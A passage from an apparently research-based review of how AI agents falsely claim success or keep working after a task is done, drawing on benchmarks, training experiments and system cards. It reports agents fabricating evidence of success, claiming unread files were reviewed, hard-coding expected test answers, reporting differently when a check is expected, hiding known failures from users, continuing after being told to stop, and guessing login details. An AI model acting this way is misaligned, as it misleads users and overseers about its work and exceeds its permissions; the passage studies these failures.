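In a separate random sample of 435 work reports, Yang and colleagues found that 162 (37.2%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 contained three or more. This rate isn't comparable with the false-success rates above because the sample includes reports on successful work, and a single wrong detail is enough for a report to count. One agent, for example, reported 14 items on a to-do list that had 10. The sessions come from public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, so they may not represent work inside companies.

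After a user challenged a false report, dealing with the problem took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. The means were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

An agent can test its work and still wrongly conclude that it succeeded. In Zeng and colleagues' coding jobs, agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 built a web page layout program that passed every public test but got the size of some elements wrong. Only two public tests covered the affected type of layout, compared with 22 in the hidden verifier. An agent's own tests can help even less, because an agent that has misunderstood the specification will repeat the mistake in its tests.

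Other agents had evidence of a problem and dismissed it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return an invalid number where the documentation required zero. It accepted the result because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. In another job, Claude Fable 5.1 ran a checking tool that flagged 11 parts of its code. The agent judged them acceptable and finished.

In successful runs of the same jobs, agents more often checked the program against something independent of their own expectations. In a job on encrypted connections, Claude Opus 5.5 built a standard set of conformance tests and fixed the errors they exposed. Gemini 4 Argon tested its version only against one existing program and failed. These cases were chosen to explain the failures, so they don't show how often each mistake occurs.

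### When agents begin to claim success

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, July 2026) examines when false claims appear during a run. It covers 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The runs used seven models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Two people reviewed each failed run, starting from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6. They marked the error that eventually caused the failure and the point after which the agent never got back on course. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In half of the runs, the agent had made that error by step 7 and had passed that point by about step 12.

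In 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated success, meaning it claimed a result or completion and backed the claim with fake evidence. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery, and the median case began at that point. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fabricate success in response to a failure they can no longer repair, and that the fabrication doesn't cause the failure.

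The timing fits that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The reviewers placed the point of no recovery in hindsight, based on whether the agent later got back on course. An agent that could still have repaired its work but faked a result instead would also never get back on course, and reviewers might place its point of no recovery where the fabrication began. To show that agents fabricate in response to a hopeless run, researchers would need to know whether the agent could still have finished the task.

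Fabrication is also a narrower category than false success. An agent can report success by mistake without faking any evidence, so the full false-success rate in these runs could be higher than 26%.

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples shows how an agent could falsely report success through an honest mistake. GPT-5 tried to move into a project folder at step 2, but the command failed without an error message. The agent continued as if the command had worked and built a website in the wrong place. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when it tried to save the finished site to the project's history. If the agent had reported success at step 22, it would have made a false claim without having seen any error.

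Chen and colleagues found a very different pattern in VIGIL, their test of agents in simulated houses. For each of the ten models they studied most closely, 65% to 88% of false-success reports came before the agent had made any progress on the task, such as moving closer to the target or changing the state of a relevant object.

Most of the remaining false successes came after partial progress, for instance when the agent had walked towards an object but failed to operate it. False claims were rare or absent on tasks more than three-quarters done, so near misses can't explain them.

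Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The agent may misjudge the scene and believe the task is done, or it may use the report as a default way to exit, whatever it has seen. Their records show only what the agent did, so they can't determine which is right. The distinction matters because an agent that misreads images needs better perception or clearer evidence, whereas one that reports by default may already have the evidence it needs and ignore it.

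Some of the false successes at zero progress could be ordinary recognition errors. In tasks that require only a click on a visible object, an agent that clicks on the wrong object has presumably made no progress by this measure, but it may report success because it mistook that object for the right one.

The default-exit explanation also requires agents to treat "success" as their standard closing message, because reporting "fail" would end an episode just as easily. That is possible, since two of the AppWorld designs reported "success" every time they closed an episode.

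Claude Sonnet 4 is the clearest candidate for this explanation in VIGIL, because it sent a report almost as often on unfinished tasks as on finished ones. But an agent that couldn't tell from the images whether the task was done would behave the same way.

Reporting by default, where an agent claims success simply to end the run, seems a less likely explanation for many false successes in Zeng and colleagues' coding test. After the first job in each project, agents spent a median of 45 minutes on a job, and they typically stopped only when some set of tests had passed. An agent that works this way and still misses a requirement has probably misjudged its work or accepted too little evidence.

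## How often do agents carry on after the work is done?

In a 2026 test, a browser agent running on Llama-3.3-70B had to log in to a practice website. It typed a username and password and clicked the login button, and the "Login" link at the top of the page changed to "Logout". As the reason for its next step, the agent wrote, "Logout link is present, indicating a successful login." That was correct, and the agent should have stopped there. Instead it clicked the link, logged itself out, and gave the final report "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

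In one run, the agent kept working after finishing the task and undid its work, so its report of success was false.

The agent failed and claimed success in 34 of 89 runs, or 38%. The developer who ran the test checked the recorded steps of 17 failures, and in all of them the agent had already logged in before it took its last step. The failure rate ranged from 10% to 60% between sessions, even though the code and instructions stayed the same and the model's randomness setting was zero.

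Mistral Small, a model from another company, did the same task on the same page and made no false claims in 20 runs. It also cited the "Logout" link as evidence of success, but then it stopped. Both models read the page correctly, so poor perception doesn't explain the difference. The test can't identify the cause because the models differ in size, training and the service that ran them.

The developer then added three unrelated links at the top of the page, which moved "Logout" from first to fourth in the list of things the agent could click. After that, Llama had no failures in 26 runs. This is unlikely to be luck, because even at a failure rate of 10%, the lowest in any session, 26 clean runs would happen only about 6% of the time.

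Moving the link protected the result, but it doesn't show that the agent got better at stopping. If the agent clicked one of the new links after logging in, it would still be logged in and the verifier would pass the run. Similarly, in three other runs the agent made the extra click but a pop-up blocked it, and all three counted as successes.

This is a small study by one developer, who wrote the harness, ran the tests and found five measurement errors along the way. They also built two new tasks to reproduce the failure, but it didn't appear in ten runs. The company that served Llama-3.3-70B has since withdrawn it, so nobody can repeat the test on the same service, although the model's weights are public. The model dates from 2024, so the 38% is a poor guide to current agents. The case is useful mainly because the agent wrote down that it had succeeded and then kept going.

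### What agents do after reaching the goal

In VIGIL, a test of agents in simulated houses, the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely finished 3,805 tasks between them and sent no report on 601, or 16%. Two models, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B, account for 367 of those missed stops. The other eight failed to report on 8% of the tasks they finished.

| Model | Tasks finished | Finished but not reported | Average steps from finishing to a correct report |
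|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 292 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 420 | 45 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 467 | 72 | 1.1 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 295 | 56 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking mode | 307 | 21 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 392 | 166 | 1.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 201 | 1.4 |

After InternVL reached the goal, most of its actions were navigation commands, and only a small fraction were reports. Qwen3-VL-32B and MiMo-Embodied-7B, a model tuned for robots, behaved similarly. After Gemini reached the goal, its most common action was to report.

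Some activity after finishing is reasonable, because the agent has to check for itself that an action worked. It may have to turn or step back to see the object, and VIGIL counts those movements as navigation. But the agents that reported correctly usually needed only one or two steps, so checking probably doesn't explain runs in which an agent wandered until its budget ran out.

Qwen3-VL-32B failed to report on 7% of finished tasks in its thinking mode, in which it reasons in writing before it acts, compared with 42% in its ordinary mode. The two modes finished different sets of tasks, and Chen and colleagues don't claim to know what caused the difference. Written reasoning isn't enough by itself, since Llama wrote down a correct reason to stop and then clicked "Logout".

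### Slow recognition or a missing trigger

InternVL tended to report success almost immediately after reaching the goal or not at all. Its correct reports came an average of only 1.4 steps after it got there. This suggests that its missed stops weren't caused by slowness to recognize a finished task, which should have made many of its correct reports several steps late.

This suggests that finishing a task often doesn't prompt InternVL to report that it is done. Giving such an agent more steps wouldn't help much, because it would spend them walking around the house.

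The averages are weaker evidence for this explanation than they appear, because they include only runs that ended in a correct report. An agent that was slow to recognize success might run out of steps first, and the average would then omit its delay. This matters most in the two task families with a budget of five steps. InternVL finished 118 tasks there without getting credit, so those families could account for up to 118 of its 201 missed stops. At least 83 must have come from families with budgets of 12 steps or more, although some of those runs may also have reached the goal shortly before the budget ran out.

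Many of the quick reports also came from easy cases. Of InternVL's 174 correct reports, 69 were in state verification, where the agent only has to look at an object and name its state. Only 16 were in the four families where the agent must operate or move something. A quick answer in state verification is weak evidence of how quickly an agent recognizes that its own work is finished.

The figures on what agents did next have a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues combined all the steps that each model took after reaching its goals, so a run with 20 wasted steps counts 20 times as much as a run with one. A few runs with long stretches of navigation could make navigation look more typical than it was.

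Even if the trigger is missing, the agent may not notice that the task is done, or it may notice and fail to act on it. Chen and colleagues' analysis can't distinguish between these explanations because it covers only the agents' actions. In the login test, Llama stated that the login had succeeded before it made the extra click, so the second explanation fits that model. Better evidence of success would help an agent that hasn't noticed the task is done, but it might not help Llama.

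### Newer models and the gap in the evidence

Newer agents also fail to stop when the work is done. GPT-6 Astra appeared to do this at times in the navigation test described earlier. In Wei and colleagues' household tasks, it lost credit for not stopping at the goal in up to 22% of the runs in which it reached the goal at some point.

Lyu and colleagues found a lower rate in their robot tests, where agents made no claim on about 5% of successful attempts. The tasks and harnesses differ too much to tell whether the models or the test conditions caused the lower rate.

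This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for false success. The previous section drew on thousands of runs in coding, customer service and robotics, and each of the larger tests included several current models. All the measured rates of missed stops above come from simulated buildings and robots. Most of the finished tasks are from VIGIL, where two open-weight models made most of the errors. These results show that some agents often carry on after finishing, but they don't support a general rate for agents that write software or handle office work.

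Missed stops are also easier to overlook than false successes. Anyone who investigates failed runs will find false successes, but a run with a missed stop often gets full credit, so nobody has a reason to review it.

### Extra actions on computers and phones

Extra steps on a desktop computer can do more damage than extra walking around a simulated house. The agent that kept adding sheets to an Excel workbook had completed its task with the first new sheet, and each further click changed the user's file.

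*Are We There Yet?* classes carrying on after the work is done as a "termination failure". Such failures affected 76 of the 431 commands that GPT-5 only partly completed. The number of missed stops among them could be well below 76, because the category includes both overreporting and underreporting. The count also leaves out any run in which the agent carried on harmlessly and still got full credit, since it covers only partly completed commands.

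Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MMBench-GUI*, looked for wasted steps across Windows, macOS, Linux, Android and the web. They tested models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and concluded that agents took too many unnecessary steps even when they succeeded. To measure efficiency, they used a score called the efficiency–quality area:

EQA = (1/N) × Σ (1 − uᵢ)

N is the number of tasks, and the sum covers only the tasks that the agent completed. For each of these, uᵢ is the share of the step allowance that the agent had used when it completed the task. An agent that completed every task almost instantly would score close to 1.

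Wang and colleagues treat a low score relative to the success rate as a sign that successful runs are wasteful, but their uᵢ also counts the steps spent on all earlier tasks, even failed ones. Suppose an agent has two tasks with an allowance of ten steps each. If it spends ten steps failing the first and completes the second in two, it has used 12 of its 20 steps, so uᵢ is 0.6 for the second task even though that run was short.

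The score is also a limited measure of underreporting because it doesn't separate steps before completion from steps after it. An agent that clicks the wrong button three times before finding the right one has been inefficient, but it hasn't continued past the end of the task. The result supports the claim that these agents wasted steps, but it can't show how many they wasted after finishing.

### What counts as a termination miss

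Bi and colleagues describe a "termination miss", the category mentioned earlier, with a formal test:

∃ n_f ∈ N_output : |N_post| > 0 ∧ continued(n_f, N_post)

Here n_f is a step in which the agent gives its final answer, and N_post is the set of steps it takes afterwards. The test records a termination miss if N_post contains at least one step and a language model judges that the agent continued to act. The test doesn't check whether the task was done.

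The Llama and Excel runs would not count, because neither agent had given its final answer when it took the extra steps. An agent that gave a wrong answer and then kept working on the problem would count, even though its task was unfinished.

Bi and colleagues' test data can't show how often agents fail to stop in ordinary use, because they created the 303 failed runs by inserting ten types of failure, in roughly equal numbers, into successful runs. They then tested how well software could diagnose the failures. A language model that read a whole run at once named the right type in only 18% to 21% of cases, while their own tool reached 46% at best. These figures cover all ten types, but they suggest that researchers can't count missed stops simply by having a language model read old runs.

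A coding agent's extra work can look like part of the job. After fixing a bug, an agent might rename functions or reorganize nearby code that the user wanted to leave alone, and the tests could still pass. To count such changes, a researcher could test the program after every edit, find the first version that met the request and compare it with the final one. Some later edits would be legitimate, such as removing temporary code, so someone would also have to judge which changes the user had asked for.

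Zeng and colleagues' coding results can't show what happened after a fix first worked, because their verifier ran only once the agent had stopped.

### Running out of budget on unfinished work

In many runs that reach the step budget, the agent never finished the task. InternVL ended 717 of its 1,000 VIGIL episodes without a report, but it had finished the task in only 201 of them. Counting all 717 as underreporting would more than triple the true figure.

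In *DevicesWorld*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested five systems on tasks that combine phones, Linux computers and smart-home devices, with a limit of 50 steps. The systems used models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the best one completed 12.5% of its tasks. Of the failed runs, 41.7% reached the step limit with the task unfinished, and the other 58.3% ended when the agent wrongly declared the task complete.

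Li and colleagues sorted the runs that used up the budget by the first serious error that led to the failure:

- In 44.6%, the agent couldn't obtain information it needed. In one task, it read a policy and a spreadsheet on the computer but never found the right time in the phone's calendar, so it didn't start updating the file.
- In 34.9%, it couldn't carry out the final operation. For example, it knew what a note should contain but got stuck in the window for creating the file.
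- In 20.5%, it received an explicit error and didn't recover, often because it repeated nearly the same action.

The work was never done in these runs, so none of them is a missed stop. Qwen3.7-Plus ran out of budget on 56% of all its tasks. A benchmark that recorded only missing reports might class it as a severe underreporter, even though its main problem was that it couldn't finish the work.

The 41.7% also leaves out any missed stops. Li and colleagues count a run as successful if the final state meets every requirement, and they count budget exhaustion only for tasks that the agent didn't complete. A run in which the agent finished at step 20 and made harmless clicks until step 50 would therefore count as a success.

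Other failure categories include both finished and unfinished work. In *LifelongAgentBench*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested open-weight models on database, operating-system and knowledge-graph tasks. They describe a "failure to commit", in which an agent carries out several operations but reaches the limit without submitting a final answer. The agent may have failed to stop when the work was done or failed to report that it had not succeeded, depending on whether its operations had already produced the right answer.

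Continuing after an unrecoverable failure is a different mistake from continuing after success, and the agent may not have detected that the failure is unrecoverable. Many of the failed Terminal-Bench runs described earlier appear to have continued long after they could no longer recover.

Giving a stuck agent more steps often doesn't help it succeed. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit from 15 to 50 steps on single-application tasks, the success rate rose by an average of only 2.7 percentage points.

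## How can training push agents towards either error?

Developers train agents mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate recorded examples of good runs. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests or another language model that reads the agent's work. Both methods can unintentionally teach an agent to claim success on failed work or to keep going after the work is done.

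### When a claim of success pays

Suppose an agent has stopped working and has to report. Let p be the chance that the task is done, as far as the agent can tell. A true claim of success earns 1 point, a false one costs L points, and an admission of failure earns r points. On average, a claim of success earns:

p − (1 − p)L

This is more than the r points for admitting failure when:

p > (r + L) / (1 + L)

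The right-hand side is the reporting threshold that the reward favors. A few values show how much it can move:

| Points for admitting failure (r) | Cost of a false claim (L) | Claiming success pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

Under the first reward, an agent with a 1% chance of having finished still gets a higher expected reward by claiming success. Raising either r or L makes the agent more cautious. But if r reaches 1, the agent can get the full reward by giving up on every task.

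Raising an agent's threshold for claiming success doesn't make it better at telling finished work from unfinished work. An agent that can't tell them apart will make fewer false claims of success, but it will also report failure on more tasks that it completed.

The formula assumes that the grader catches every false claim. If it instead accepts a share f of them, an agent that is certain it has failed earns f − (1 − f)L on average by claiming success. Suppose that admitting failure earns 0. With no penalty for false claims (L = 0), claiming success scores better on average if the grader accepts any of them. With L = 1, it scores better only if the grader accepts more than half, and with L = 9, only if the grader accepts more than 90%.

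### When carrying on pays

An agent can also keep working. Suppose the next step has a chance q of completing an unfinished task and a chance d of spoiling a finished one. Taking that step changes the chance that the task is done by:

(1 − p)q − pd

If the grader scores only the final state and doesn't penalize extra steps, an agent benefits from continuing whenever another step is more likely to complete unfinished work than to break finished work. Suppose an agent is 90% sure it has finished, and another step would have a 5% chance of completing the work if it is unfinished and no chance of breaking it if it is finished. Taking that step raises the agent's expected chance of success by half a percentage point. Even an agent that is certain it has finished loses nothing by continuing if its steps are harmless, so this reward gives it no reason to stop.

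Charging for each step gives it one. At a cost of 0.01 points, the agent in the example should stop, because the next step is worth only 0.005. But the charge can also make it worth abandoning unfinished work. If the agent is only 30% sure and the next step has a 1% chance of completing the task, that step is worth 0.007 points, so the agent should again stop. If false claims cost nothing, it should then claim success. A charge meant to prevent missed stops can therefore produce false successes. (Looking one step ahead undervalues steps that pay off later, so the exact point at which to stop depends on the whole plan.)

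A penalty for false reports can also push an agent towards underreporting. Suppose a correct claim of success earns one point, a false one loses L = 9 points, and admitting failure earns nothing. An agent that is 85% sure it has succeeded would lose half a point on average by saying so. Silence earns zero, so the agent does better to let the budget run out, even though the task is probably done. Awarding points for admitting failure would give the agent a reason to report failure, but that report would be wrong 85% of the time.

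If the grader rewards the final state and only deducts points for false reports, a true report adds nothing to the score. The agent then never scores worse by staying silent than by claiming success, however sure it is that it succeeded.

These calculations show what a reward favors, which may differ from what a model learns. The evidence for the proposed causes varies widely:

| Proposed cause | Error | Evidence |
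|---|---|---|
| The reward pays for claims that nobody checks | Overreporting | Training experiments on small models |
| Admitting failure earns nothing | Overreporting | Theory, with partial support from training experiments |
| The agent works to the check it expects | Mainly overreporting | Comparisons within one training run, and tests of finished models |
| Graders favor confident wording | Overreporting | Inferred from benchmarks and finished models |
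| Demonstrations contain few stops | Underreporting | Conjecture |
| Steps are free, or persistence earns a reward | Underreporting | Theory and the behavior of finished models |

### Paying for claims that nobody checks

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested how the reward for an unchecked claim affects honesty. In one task, a model has to judge whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it also supplies an input on which the function fails, and a program checks that input. If it answers "correct", it gets a reward without any check. Answering "correct" for a buggy function is therefore a bluff that is always rewarded, like a false claim of success that the grader can't detect.

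Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that bluffing would take over if it earned more reward than an honest attempt did on average. Before this training, one of their coding models supplied a valid input in 73.5% of its attempts. If a valid input earns 1 point, bluffing should therefore take over once a bluff earns more than about 0.735 points. The predicted tipping point is a reward ratio of 1, where the ratio is the average reward for an honest attempt divided by the reward for a bluff.

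They varied this ratio in seven conditions covering code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in a collapse, which they defined as honest answers on at most 20% of the items where a bluff was possible. In six of the seven conditions, they found a lower ratio at which every model collapsed. Because they changed the reward and kept the starting model and task the same, these experiments isolate the reward as a cause.

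In a further test, some models trained with a lottery instead of a real check. The lottery rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's success rate before training. The two rewards were worth the same at the start, but getting better at the task didn't increase the reward from the lottery. On one set of logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, all four models trained with the real check became less honest and then recovered, ending at 68% to 85%, while honesty collapsed in all four lottery models. With the real check, honest attempts improved until they earned more reward than bluffing.

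Rewarding the honest answer too heavily caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two coding models classified only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct and labeled most of the rest buggy. The equivalent error for an agent would be an underclaim. At a ratio of 2, the models' accuracy on correct functions was about the same as before training.

The correct functions also made bluffing more common early in training. The right answer for these functions was "correct", and learning to give it made the models more likely to give it for buggy functions too. Even slightly above the tipping point, honesty on code fell almost to zero before it recovered. In a single run that used only buggy functions, honesty rose from the start. An agent trained mainly on tasks it can complete might similarly learn to say "done" too often, but this experiment didn't test agents.

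In one of the logic-puzzle conditions, Bottman and Oblomkov also examined the internal activity of models whose honesty had collapsed. A simple classifier that they had fitted before the training could still recover the right answer from this activity, so the models had kept the information they needed but no longer reported it.

The models were small, dated from 2024 and gave a single answer instead of working through a long run. Bottman and Oblomkov also deliberately rewarded bluffs, so the results show that rewarding bluffs can cause false claims, but not how often developers do so by accident.

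### Giving admitted failure no credit

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that ordinary scoring encourages bluffing. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, guessing scores better on average than saying "I don't know", because any guess has some chance of being right. The paper examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine score this way, including SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software and passes if its change satisfies the tests.

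They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and basing the penalty for a wrong answer on that threshold. For a threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, which gives the penalties of 1 and 9 in the table above.

Kalai and colleagues support this claim with a mathematical argument and a survey of benchmarks, but they didn't train a model to test it. The argument also applies less directly to agents than to question answering. A grader that only runs tests doesn't score the final report, so an agent can submit its best attempt, admit that it may be wrong and still get full credit if the tests pass. This rewards attempting the task over giving up, but it doesn't directly reward a false report. The argument applies fully only when an agent loses credit for admitting failure.

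Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics condition tests the effect of rewarding a model for admitting that it doesn't know. The model got 70.1% of problems right when it answered. With no penalty for mistakes, the formula predicts that it should keep answering as long as "I don't know" scores less than about 0.70 points. It did keep answering below that amount, and it gave up on at least 80% of problems when the reward was high enough. This supports the idea that credit for admitting failure changes what a model reports, but the error it demonstrates is giving up too often when that credit is too generous.

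Rewarding only the outcome can also encourage an agent to stop before it has enough evidence. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), one training method scores an agent's stated beliefs at every turn of a game, but rewards its decision to continue or answer based only on the outcome. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as an answer based on evidence.

A 2026 series of experiments on "task gaming", meaning actions that make a task look complete when it isn't, tested how partial credit affects a model that has already been trained. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, and it could see how the submission program calculated its score. One of the six tests wrongly required the function to treat 7 as not prime, so an honest solution could pass only five. When any failed test meant a score of zero, the model cheated by writing in the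 expected answers more than ten times as often as when it got credit for each test passed.

Partial credit reduced cheating, which fits the formula because partial credit rewards honest but incomplete work. The formula also predicts that more credit reduces cheating further, but the amount made little difference. The experimenters changed the score shown to a model that had already been trained, so the result doesn't show what kind of training produced this response.

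### Working to the expected check

An agent may stop when its work seems good enough for the grader, even if it doesn't meet the user's request. Fu describes seeing this during reinforcement learning in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*. In its written reasoning, the agent guessed which tests the grader would run. It then wrote a couple of easy tests, passed them and declared the task done, although it hadn't tested unusual cases or met the real requirement.

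Fu distinguishes this from ordinary cheating because the agent doesn't alter the tests or exploit a fault in the scoring. Forcing the agent to continue or giving it better fine-tuning examples helped considerably. But Fu says the cause is still unclear and the problem tends to get worse in larger, more capable models. This is a practitioner's observation, with no controlled comparison.

Fu also cites a simpler example from MONA, a Google DeepMind project. An agent that had to write its own tests learned to check only that a function returned an empty list when given an empty list. It then wrote a function that always returned an empty list, which passed the agent's test but did badly on the hidden tests.

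*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest look at how training changes this tendency. It compares two checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's 2025 model o3, one from early in training and one from late in training. The reinforcement learning between them aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training.

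Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on documents stating that the grader rewards task completion, and another on documents stating that the grader rewards honesty. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
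|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as the model's behavior came to depend more strongly on what the grader supposedly wanted. The late checkpoint wasn't simply less honest, since it kept the promise more often than the early one when the documents favored honesty. The early checkpoint's normal rate isn't 40% either, because it broke the promise much more often before it had seen either set of documents.

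Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding tests, where the supposed preferences of users and developers had a much steadier influence. But these results come from a single training run, with no comparison run using a different reward, so they don't show which part of the training was responsible.

A separate comparison isolates the effect of training a model to cheat on tests. A version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained this way shifted its behavior by an average of 86 percentage points to match the grader's supposed preferences, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This training was designed to reward cheating, so ordinary training could have a much smaller effect.

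The task-gaming experiments show how an expected check can affect a final report. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to make a program draw a chart in under 150 milliseconds without changing the picture. It was supposed to mark the change ready for review if it succeeded and undo its work if it failed. The automatic test for speed and accuracy was switched off.

In one run, the agent met the time limit by changing the picture and marked the work ready anyway. The experimenters reran it many times from a point shortly before that decision. A message that the automatic test was back on eliminated the false reports, while a similar message that it was still off had little effect. The agent's expectation of a check therefore affected what it reported. This type of deliberate violation was rare, occurring in 2 of 77 complete runs.

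A second version of the experiment suggests a different cause. The experimenters made the timing tool unreliable, and the agent often assumed that its program would be fast enough on a quieter computer. When they repeated one such run from the same point, the agent marked the work ready in 73 of 96 repeats. After a message that the automatic test was back on, it did so in 55 of 57 repeats. Expecting a test didn't deter the agent here, so these claims look more like wishful thinking than an attempt to avoid detection.

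### Graders that favor confident wording

If the grader reads the final report, training can reward a convincing account as well as good work. Kalai and colleagues note that language-model graders sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct. Of their ten benchmarks, only WildBench doesn't score answers simply as right or wrong, and under its scoring guide "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing false information. Such graders make f, as defined earlier, larger than zero.

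In the task-gaming experiments, DeepSeek V4 Pro invented a benchmark result in 38 of 100 repeats of its final report on a run with unreliable timings. Its written reasoning showed no plan to deceive. The experimenters suggest that misleading reports may be a habit that earned high scores from graders during training, but they didn't train a model to test this.

Other false reports came from models that had noticed the problem. In another of these tests, gpt-oss-120b often avoided fixing errors it had been told to fix. When asked whether the task was fully complete and correct, it acknowledged in its reasoning in 92% of cases that the task was not, but told the user so in only 33%. Making models better at recognizing unfinished work would do little to correct those reports.

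In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found misleading reports in models from seven developers. They asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to process in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent failed to open at least one file. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files.

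These aren't necessarily false successes in the sense used so far, because Smyth and colleagues checked what the agent had read and not whether its conclusions were right. But agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that opened every file.

The models misreported incomplete work in very different ways. In its incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review 59% of the time and never just left the gap unmentioned. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs but left the gap unmentioned in 66%. Training may have shaped these habits, but the two models also ran in different harnesses, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of the harness. An agent might also make a false claim because it has lost track of which files it opened.

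### Changes between released models

Recent system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models, report that models make fewer misleading claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it completed a task, and that it cheats in its training tasks at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model.

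That improvement didn't extend to every kind of honesty. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to state things it knew to be false when it was instructed to and judged the harm to be low. On factual questions, it gave more right and more wrong answers than Mythos 5 because it less often declined to answer.

Anthropic also found that some of its computer-use training tasks accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details. Related cheating then appeared in tasks outside the training set, and Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from future training runs. The episode shows how a grading error could affect behavior elsewhere, although it involved unauthorized actions rather than false reports.

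OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. OpenAI gave both models the same earlier conversation and had each produce the next turn. A monitoring model flagged lower-severity misbehavior, the category that includes overclaiming success, in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. It also flagged Astra less often for deception and for concealing uncertainty.

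This comparison of two finished models is well matched, but it doesn't show which change in training helped, because OpenAI changed several things, including the data and the grading during reinforcement learning. Astra also wrote about possibly being in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Some of Astra's better behavior might therefore depend on expecting a test, although its rate of more serious misbehavior was still much lower than Sol's in the tasks where neither model mentioned one.

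OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned grading, rewards or monitoring slightly more often as training went on, though this varied between sets of tasks. So a model can reason more about its grader and still produce fewer misleading reports than its predecessor.

### Learning to carry on

Researchers have tested explanations for underreporting much less directly than those for overreporting. One possible explanation is that demonstrations contain too few examples of stopping. A demonstration with 30 actions has only one stop, so if the model learns equally from each action, stops make up about 3% of its examples. If the recording ends without an explicit report, it may contain no example of stopping.

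The choice of demonstrations could also encourage overreporting. One comparison method in *Lazy Agents* fine-tunes a model only on a teacher's winning games, so the model gets no examples of admitting failure. Fu's success with better fine-tuning examples suggests that demonstrations can affect when agents stop, but none of the training experiments above varied the number of stops. The large difference in missed stops between the two modes of Qwen3-VL-32B doesn't settle the question either, because nobody isolated its cause.

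Rewards that don't penalize extra steps are another plausible reason agents continue after the work is done. Wang and colleagues point out that benchmarks for screen-control agents mostly measure accuracy and success, with little emphasis on efficiency. Developers may reward agents in the same way during training.

*Trace2World* (2026), a paper on training agents to operate apps, sorts its trained agent's failures into seven types. These include both false completion and overdue termination, but the sorting can't show which part of the training caused either one.

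Training that rewards persistence or thoroughness might also make agents reluctant to stop. In the chart task, the experimenters told Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro that the project had been cancelled, that their changes would be deleted and that no further work was needed. Both often kept trying to make the program faster. Gemini sometimes continued even after it was asked to call the function that ends the session.

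When a user asked only what a computer environment was for, Gemini also spent 13.6 steps on average, and up to 80, exploring it, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9. The chart task and this question both show agents working beyond what the user needed, but neither is a standard missed stop, because the chart program was still too slow and the question had no fixed point at which the answer was complete. Both models also gave misleading reports about the chart task, so the same agent can work too long and still claim too much.

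## How do instructions and feedback change each error?

Instructions can greatly change how often an agent makes false claims. In one 2026 experiment, requiring agents to write a line marking each lookup "OK" or "FAILED" cut the rate of unsupported answers and false excuses from 14.1% to 0.9%. In another, agents wrongly declared a task complete in 6.2% of responses, and in 64.4% when the researchers removed a tool and assigned the remaining step to another system.

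Researchers have done much less testing of how instructions and feedback affect an agent's failure to stop when the work is done. Removing two warnings against unsupported success claims barely changed how often one agent that severely underreported failed to report. OpenAI and Anthropic both suggest instructions that push agents to keep working, but the main result OpenAI cites for its version is from a test of three instructions together, and it doesn't measure stopping.

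### When a tool returns nothing usable

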